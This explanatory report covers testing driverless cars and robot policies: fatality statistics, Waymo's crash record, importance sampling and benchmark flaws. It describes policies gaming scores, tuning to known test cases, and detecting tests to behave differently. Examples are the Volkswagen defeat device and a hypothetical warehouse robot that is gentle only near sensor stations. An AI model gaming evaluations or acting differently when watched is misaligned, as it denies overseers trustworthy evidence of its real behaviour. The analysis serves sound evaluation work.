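The human scores on RoboDojo show how a simulated test could make a policy look superhuman when it isn't. Expert operators controlling the robot remotely completed every real trial, but only 76% of the simulated trials and 64% of the simulated trials that needed precision. The simulated and real tasks differ, so this gap doesn't measure the simulator's effect exactly. Still, a policy that succeeded in 80% of the simulated trials would outscore the experts there, and could be far worse than them on a real robot.

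## Rare failures and the evidence that a driverless car is safe

A few hundred real trials can show how often a robot drops a mug, but the driving failures that matter most are far rarer. Americans have roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs about 4,000 cars. In the spring of 2026, those cars covered about 50 million miles in three months. If they were as dangerous as the average car, there would be about one death every six months. If they were ten times safer, there would be about one every five years. A developer therefore gets less feedback about deaths as its cars improve.

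### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, each independent of the others. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After $n$ miles with no fatal crash, a developer can reject any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

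By the *rule of three*, after $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$. The same rule applies to any rare failure, so a robot that breaks nothing in 300 trials could still be breaking something once in every 100 trials.

In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To bring $3/n$ down to that rate, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death, the figure that Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), gave in their report for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. (This treats each death as a separate event, although one crash can kill several people.)

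Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and only if no one had died. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the car's true rate, the number of miles is roughly

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

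This is close to the formula for comparing two robot policies. The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided, and the 0.842 again gives 80% power. For a car that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion miles. They also give a figure of 5 billion, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. For a car that causes 5% fewer deaths, they get 215 billion miles.

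Since then, the death rate for human drivers rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to a projected 1.10 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a later NHTSA estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the 275 million death-free miles needed would rise to 294 million. A car that was 20% safer than the drivers of 2021 would have a rate of 1.10, which is higher than the human rate in the first half of 2026.

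The table uses the 2026 rate and assumes 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's recent pace.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed to show it | Time at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 620 million | 3 years |
| 50% | 1.9 billion | almost 10 years |
| 20% | 12 billion | 60 years |
| 5% | 230 billion | over 1,100 years |

The formula above gives the last two rows of the table but fails for the first. For an 80% reduction it gives 190 million miles, although even a fleet with no deaths needs 294 million. The formula treats the number of deaths as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the expected number is below one. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's estimates, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for this reason, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The first two rows of the table use exact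 probabilities for small counts.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that still holds. Large commercial fleets have made it feasible to demonstrate a big reduction in deaths within a few years, but the evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crashes and compares them with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table covers every crash of each kind, whoever was at fault. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals do not account for uncertainty in the human rates.

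| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
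| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The results have remained stable as the miles have grown. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Waymo's researchers sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types. Waymo summarises the results as 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles. The press repeated that figure widely, but the 271-million-mile data have since replaced it.

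Chance does not plausibly explain the reduction in injuries. Even at the upper end of the interval for serious crashes, driverless cars would have had about nine where human drivers would have had 58, which is a very large improvement. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes makes sense because a car has limited control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about 2.8 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average would have no deaths over that distance about 6% of the time, so even a clean record would fall just short of the usual standard of evidence for showing that it is safer than average. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles. Its count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so the number of fatal crashes is between zero and three. Zero would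 be encouraging, but three would be about what we would expect at the national rate. That rate is only a rough guide because it includes motorways and motorcycles.

Deaths have probably fallen, since speeding, drunkenness and distraction contribute to many fatal crashes and Waymo designs its cars to avoid all three. But deaths may have fallen by more or less than serious injuries, because the mix of crashes has changed. Waymo's cars have avoided almost all the expected intersection injuries but only half the rear-end ones, so the share of injury crashes that kill someone could be higher or lower than it is for human drivers.

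### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reported from its own comparison that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

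The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count, because operators of driverless cars must report any contact that damages property to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. IIHS researchers read the operators' reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22% of 736 reports from several companies qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes over about 50 million miles, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 of its crashes.

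Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, gives the results by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two measures cover different outcomes, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive most, so the numbers needn't match. Still, the gap shows how much a city's result can depend on the method.

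IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The public crash reports therefore can't show whether a rival is safer than Waymo or more dangerous than the average driver, and Waymo's record doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A driverless taxi and an average driver differ in where they drive, when they drive and how fully their crashes are recorded. Waymo adjusts for location by using crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaving out motorways, and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis spend more time. It cannot yet adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark makes human drivers look too safe if taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, and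 too dangerous if they do less.

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas gets much snow. The results therefore apply to surface streets in cities with mild winters. A good record there is weaker evidence of safety on a country road in winter, just as 200 trials with one mug provide little evidence about other mugs.

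Under-reporting could bias the comparison the other way. Waymo raises the human injury rate because of a federal estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Most of the reduction remains without this correction. The human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags are not corrected this way, so they may understate Waymo's advantage, since human drivers probably report less completely than Waymo does.

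Some critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae reports an argument that the data therefore mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, it would prevent about one crash in eight. Waymo also cites a study of 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with it. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The second comparison answers the objection about old cars fairly well, though Swiss Re is a Waymo partner.

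It does not answer the point about drunk drivers. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can directly calculate the crash rate for those miles. The issue matters most for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing all of those crashes and leaving the mileage unchanged would lower the human rate from 1.02 to about 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 500 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. This is a crude estimate, because alcohol doesn't cause every crash in which it is present, and drunk drivers' miles should be removed as well. But being safer than the average driver is an easier standard than being safer than a sober one, and a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs the second comparison.

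Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote human assistant in unusual situations, and Waymo acknowledges that this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. It points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice. The crash record therefore measures the policy and its assistants together, which is enough to judge how safe a passenger is but not whether the policy alone is superhuman.

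Finally, the 271 million miles span many versions of the software. An update could make the car less safe, and the miles driven on earlier versions would hide the change for a while. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a technology. Waymo also evaluates each new release separately before using it.

By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that a single software release was no worse than human drivers, who have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on these streets. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take almost a year and a half without one, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then.

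### Failures that the average hides

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had fully installed the fix by 17 November that year. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix.

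One of them happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), federal crash investigators found that the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, so human drivers make this mistake too.

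Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, and the crash table doesn't count a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, a fleet could repeat the error thousands of times before it affected the fleet's injury rate. By then, the developer would have had thousands of chances to notice the problem another way.

Every car with the same software may misread a stop arm in the same way, whereas a human driver's mistake is confined to one car. The confidence intervals above assume that crashes happen independently, but a situation the cars have rarely met, such as a flood or a citywide power cut, could cause many failures in one afternoon. Past data would give little warning of this.

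Other incidents are hard to score. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but still hit a student who had stepped out between two queuing cars. She reported minor injuries. The collision would count as one injury crash, though an ordinary driver might have hit her harder or might have slowed down earlier near a school. In August, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died after, according to police, another car hit him and sent him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault includes his death. Only two or three deaths would be expected in the whole record, so one case like this could change the conclusion.

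Ignoring fault is still the better rule for a statistical comparison, because human drivers' records also include crashes that other people caused. It also keeps the company from deciding which crashes to excuse. How a car responds to someone else's mistake can also matter a great deal. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the taxi business.

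Infobae quotes Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations by playing down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. It also quotes David Harkey, the president of IIHS, who accepts that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale but thinks the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Raw crash counts can also make the cars look more dangerous than they are. Waymo reported 797 crashes to the government in six months, but that total includes any physical contact. Among the collisions with vehicles or objects for which Waymo estimates the change in a vehicle's speed, 41% changed it by less than one mile per hour.

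### Learning from near misses

Since crashes are rare, a developer might count more frequent events, such as hard braking. A common measure is *time to collision*, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. A developer can record every time this falls below a threshold and have thousands of events within days.

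These events help only if they predict crashes. The link is

$$\text{crash rate}=\text{near-miss rate}\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{near miss})$$

Halving near misses halves crashes only if the share of near misses that end in a crash stays the same. A new version of the software that brakes later and more sharply might have half as many near misses, each twice as likely to end in a crash, and the crash rate would not change. A car that brakes hard for shadows could have more near misses and fewer crashes.

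There is some evidence of a stable link between near crashes and crashes for human drivers. Researchers at Virginia Tech put cameras and sensors in 100 cars for about a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*, found that the two tended to rise and fall together. Using near crashes made estimates of risk more precise, but also tended to make risky behaviour look less dangerous than it was. The precision improves because the relative error of a count of $x$ independent events is about $1/\sqrt{x}$, which is 12% for 69 crashes and under 4% for 761 near crashes.

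Most of those crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence about deaths. It was also a study of human drivers. A driverless car has different reaction times and blind spots, so its developer would have to establish the link again, perhaps after each major update. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are probably enough to test whether some near-miss measure predicts injuries for its cars, but not whether it predicts deaths.

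Using near misses as a reward signal could also lead a policy to game the measure. For example, it could avoid a penalty for hard braking by braking gently when it should brake hard.

### Simulating the dangerous cases

A simulator can produce crashes without hurting anyone, but plain simulation also wastes most of its runs. Suppose a car crashes with probability $P$ in a simulated minute of driving. After $N$ runs, the relative error of the estimated probability is

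$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}$$

For an error of 10%, the developer needs $NP=100$, or about 100 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that takes 100 million runs.

*Importance sampling* draws dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, each crash counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash:

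$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ ends in a crash}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A situation that the test makes a thousand times more common gets a thousandth of the weight, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose the car ahead slams on its brakes in one run out of 100,000, and the car under test hits it in 10% of those cases. The crash probability is one in a million. Now suppose the developer makes the car ahead slam on its brakes in half of all runs. Then 5% of runs end in a crash, and each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The average over all runs is 0.05 × 0.00002, which is again one in a million. Estimating the probability with a 10% error now takes about 1,900 runs, about 50,000 times fewer than without this change.

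Importance sampling saves time only on dangers that the developer already knows how to produce in a test, so it can also give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose the car has another weakness that the developer hasn't thought of, and it causes a crash in one ordinary run out of a million. The true crash probability is then two in a million. But only half of the 1,900 runs are ordinary, so the chance that the other weakness appears in any of them is about 0.1%. The developer would almost certainly report one in a million, with a small margin of error.

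Choosing $q$ by hand works for one car braking on a straight road, but in real traffic dozens of vehicles act many times a second, and only a few combinations of their actions are dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to find those combinations (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, much as a language model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. They cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the critical ones together, so that nearly every update provided useful information.

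They then tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, with simulated vehicles added to what the car perceived. Their method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic. If the same speed-up applied to the 12 billion miles needed to show a 20% reduction in deaths, the test would need between 120,000 and 12 million miles.

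But the method takes $p(x)$, the frequency of each situation, from a model of traffic. If real drivers slam on their brakes twice as often as the model's drivers, the true crash rate from that cause is twice the estimate, and further runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The model also has to reproduce other people's reactions accurately, and GIGAFLOW's results depend on this too.

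A simulator must be far more accurate to predict rare events than common ones. The earlier bound on the sim-to-real gap, $H\varepsilon$, is informative about a crash with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring over 1,000 steps only if the simulator's error per step, $\varepsilon$, is below one in a billion. The actual gap can be smaller than this worst-case bound, but the simulator's developer would need evidence that it is.

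Researchers have made some progress in making simulated traffic realistic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers on recordings from a roundabout in Michigan and added a component to make them crash about as often as real ones. The simulated traffic reproduced the rates and types of real crashes there fairly closely. This is one of the few direct tests of whether simulated traffic has realistic crashes. However, a roundabout has low speeds and few fatal accidents, and a model that fits one junction may not fit another.

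To study deaths more directly, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The result suggests that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people. But the study cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

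Road data can expose some of these errors. If a simulator predicts how often Waymo's cars injure someone at intersections, in rear-end collisions and at crossings, the company can compare each prediction with crashes that have already happened. It has at most three fatal crashes to compare with a prediction about deaths.

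## Physical tests that are hard to game

Serious crashes are rare, so developers and regulators depend on tests that produce results sooner. But a car or robot can pass a test without being good at its job. The policy controlling it can exploit a flaw in the scoring, much as language models do in digital tasks. Its developer can tune it to test cases known in advance. It can also detect a test and behave differently during it. Driving research, robot benchmarks and the car industry each provide a well-documented example.

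### Driving by speedometer

The cheapest way to test a driving model is *open-loop* testing. The model receives a recording of a person's drive and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. Its score is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. The model's predictions don't affect what it sees next. In *closed-loop* testing, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes the scene that follows.

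For years, researchers compared driving models by their open-loop error on a dataset called nuScenes. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on readings such as the car's speed and past path, without camera or laser data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of models that used such data.

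The past path came from a human driver, so it might have given away part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and kept only the speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". Their network's average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, two leading camera-based models that also received the car's speed.

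The score has this flaw because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images but halved the speed given to VAD, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

A second common score, the rate of predicted collisions, was also easy to improve while making the planned paths worse in other ways. UniAD has an optional step that shifts its planned path away from other road users. This step cut predicted collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it raised the rate at which paths hit the kerb, which nobody had been scoring, from 1.72% to 7.83%.

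Small errors also matter less in an open-loop test than on a road. Suppose a model heads one degree to the left of its lane at 10 metres per second. After three seconds its predicted path is half a metre off, which is a fairly good score. The test then puts the car back where the human driver was. In a closed loop the car stays on its heading, and after ten seconds it is 1.7 metres off, about half a lane.

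In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that planners that did better on one kind of score could even do worse on the other. They tested planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planners received accurate positions for the surrounding traffic, so the scores reflect planning rather than vision.

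| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open: a network given only the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| IDM: a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed: tries 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed with an adjusted long-range path | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Hybrid shows how little the open-loop score reflected driving ability. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path. Dauner and colleagues left those two seconds unchanged and trained a network to make the rest of the path more like a human's. The open-loop score doubled while the driving stayed the same, and an early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which rewarded both the open-loop score and driving in simulation. The team reported this openly and used it to argue that predicting what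 a driver will do is a different task from driving.

Open-loop tests can be useful if the recordings are varied enough. On the more demanding scenes of *DriveE2E* (2025), the camera-free network of Zhai and colleagues had the largest path error and also drove worst in closed-loop tests.

### The benchmarks that replaced them

By 2026, two of the most widely used benchmarks for driving models were NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM gives the model real camera images once and asks for a four-second plan. A program then works out what would happen if the car followed the plan while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the score as

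$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the road. The other terms are time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. A serious mistake can reduce the whole score to zero, which was not true of the old distance error. NAVSIM's second version adds a stage in which the model continues from new positions, using synthetic images.

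Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. The model drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, with traffic that reacts to it, and loses part of its score each time it collides with something, runs a red light or drives very slowly for a stretch.

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores across eight models. The old distance error had no detectable relationship with closed-loop driving across seven models. (They report a correlation of −0.36, but the scores they list give about −0.14.) Eight models is a small sample, however. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists scores on both benchmarks for three other camera-based models. Adding these lowers the 0.90 correlation to about 0.5, partly because one of them, DrivoR, scores higher than all eight on NAVSIM but poorly on Bench2Drive. The researchers reimplemented DrivoR for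 Bench2Drive themselves, and their version may be weaker than one its designers could have made.

In another version of the blank-camera test, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's current images with stored information from up to ten earlier drives near the same spot. This gave the model the location of the road and crossings, but no way to detect whether a pedestrian was there or a light was red.

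| Benchmark | DrivoR with cameras | DrivoR with memories only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 |

On NAVSIM, the model that couldn't see the traffic did almost as well as the one that could. The car's initial speed and acceleration often showed that the human driver had already begun to brake, and little else could go wrong in four seconds. The model also drove cautiously, which lowers the score only slightly under the formula above. It lost 4 points of progress, and because progress has a weight of 5/12, this accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.6 points between the two scores. On Bench2Drive, the car starts from a standstill and drives for much longer, so neither the initial readings nor cautious driving helps much.

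A high correlation across existing models therefore doesn't show that a score is hard to game. The memory model scores 91.1 on NAVSIM, which would rank it fourth among the eight models in the correlation study, but it drives worse on Bench2Drive than any of them.

Closed-loop scores have flaws too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's standard controller often ignored a model's steering and aimed for the next point on the route instead. When they stopped the controller from doing this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A program with no sensors that drove at a constant 5 metres per second towards the next point scored 48.57 under the standard controller. The benchmark's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still, so cars that got stuck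 were rated the most comfortable.

There is much less evidence on how well these scores match results on real roads. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a simulator based on a learned world model ranked six versions of Xiaomi's driving policy in the same order as tests in real vehicles did. For late braking, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.84, but with only six versions the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Xiaomi also ran the test itself, on its own policy.

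### Robots that know the test

LIBERO is a popular set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Developers train policies on demonstrations of the same tasks that the test uses, and the objects start in familiar places. Many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes such scores largely to memorising the training set rather than understanding the instructions.

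*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) checks this by changing one thing at a time, such as the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting or the layout of the objects. Its tests of the policy OpenVLA-OFT appear below, along with two results from October 2026, one from *RoboSeed*, which tested ABot-M0, and one from *ΔWAM*, which introduces the policy of the same name.

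| Policy | Standard LIBERO | All LIBERO-Plus changes | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

These three policies score about the same on the standard test but clearly differ on the changed versions. New lighting and backgrounds do little harm, with ABot-M0 still succeeding about 94% of the time. Moving the camera does much more harm. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it cut a policy's success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%. This is plausibly because these policies learn which arm movement goes with which picture, and a different viewpoint changes the whole picture.

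Newer policies cope better with the changed versions of the test, so memorisation is only part of the explanation. The weakness would matter in a home, but it doesn't matter for a factory arm with a camera bolted beside it. The changed versions are now public too, so developers can tune to them. Researchers keep producing new variants. The latest, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), measures how far each policy's score falls from its own undisturbed score.

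A developer can also choose test conditions that suit its product. California long required companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver to report *disengagements*, times when the driver took over for safety or the system failed. The press ranked companies by miles per disengagement. But a company testing on wide suburban roads might report 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles, while one testing in central San Francisco might report 100 over the same distance, even if the second had the better car. A company could also reduce its count by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure also doesn't work for cars without a safety driver, since nobody is there to take over.

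In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with reports of specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in the road. Starting in July 2026, state law lets the police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices are harder to game because the police, rather than the company, decide when to write one.

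### Cars that recognised the test

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over roughly 482,000 diesel cars it had sold in the country, from model years 2009 to 2015. According to the notice, software in the cars detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, for example, the wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers.

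During a test, the software ran the emission controls properly. On the road it made them less effective, and the cars produced nitrogen oxides at 10 to 40 times the permitted level, depending on how they were driven. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, because the cars did pass it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board.

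In theory, a learned policy could acquire by accident the behaviour that Volkswagen's engineers programmed deliberately. Suppose a warehouse robot loses reward for rough handling only at stations with a force sensor, and those stations have a yellow frame. Training would favour a policy that is gentle near yellow frames and fast everywhere else.

### What the defences cost and how they fail

Hidden, randomly chosen cases mainly stop developers from tuning to the test. If a robot can handle only 90% of the arrangements it might meet, a random set of 20 will include at least one it can't handle about 88% of the time. The main drawback is that someone must keep making new cases, because a hidden test becomes less reliable with reuse. If a developer submits 20 versions of a policy to the same hidden test of 200 trials, and every version has a true success rate of 80%, the best will score about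 85% by luck alone, and the developer will be tempted to report that one.

Randomisation also fails to prevent gaming if the range of test conditions is too narrow. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, widened the range of conditions around its standard crash-avoidance cases in its 2026 protocols. An emergency braking system tuned to one speed and one dummy is therefore less likely to earn full marks. Carmakers can still tune to the published range, but the closer that range is to ordinary traffic, the more such tuning improves the car.

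An independent tester can stop a developer from choosing the best run, resetting objects to make the task easier or supplying a specially prepared machine, particularly if the tester buys the product from a shop. The tester needs staff, equipment and access, which is hard to get in robotics. Understanding Robots finds almost no independent evaluation of the leading American robot models, partly because few companies release their models. The American entries on public leaderboards come mostly from organisations such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, which have reasons to publish. But independence alone wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because its cars would have passed the official test in any laboratory.

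Closed-loop scoring removes the reward for copying a recorded driver, but it can take hours per model in CARLA, and results vary between runs. Scores also depend on the software around the model, as Bench2Drive's steering fault showed. A simple precaution is to enter a deliberately bad policy, such as one with no cameras, because a high score would reveal a flaw in the test.

The simulator needs spot checks against driving on the track and the road. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from real drives, replayed the first two seconds of each in a simulator and let the driving policy control the next eight. It then compared measures such as distance from the lane centre with those from the real car, and found a high correlation. Such checks can expose a policy that exploits the simulator, but they require instrumented cars and many miles of driving. They also cover only what happened on those drives,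 which in *Sim2Val* included intersections, curves and stops.

Mandatory incident reports can show that a product behaves worse in use than in tests. They cost little, but depend on the developer's honesty and on how the rules define an incident. After the 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise's first reports to the federal government left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Crash reports would also miss most of the times Waymo's cars passed a school bus.

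Continuous monitoring after release catches more problems, since it can include near misses and traffic violations. It is the best defence against a product that detects when it is being tested, because it measures how the product behaves in ordinary use. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, and the developer usually holds the data.

### The approval rules in 2026

No single defence stops every kind of gaming, and regulators have begun to require several at once. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. A manufacturer has to provide several kinds of evidence:

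- an audited system for managing safety over the product's whole life;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads;
- proof that its simulators and other test environments are credible;
- continuous monitoring and reporting after release, with a data recorder in every vehicle.

The manufacturer assembles its evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In its report of the forum's March session, the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs says the rules rely more on this argument, the management system and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark. That makes them harder to game by tuning, because there is no short list of cases to tune to. But a well-written document can persuade an auditor, whereas it can't change the result of a track test. One late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), addresses part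 of this problem by making manufacturers state what each simulator covers and where its limits are.

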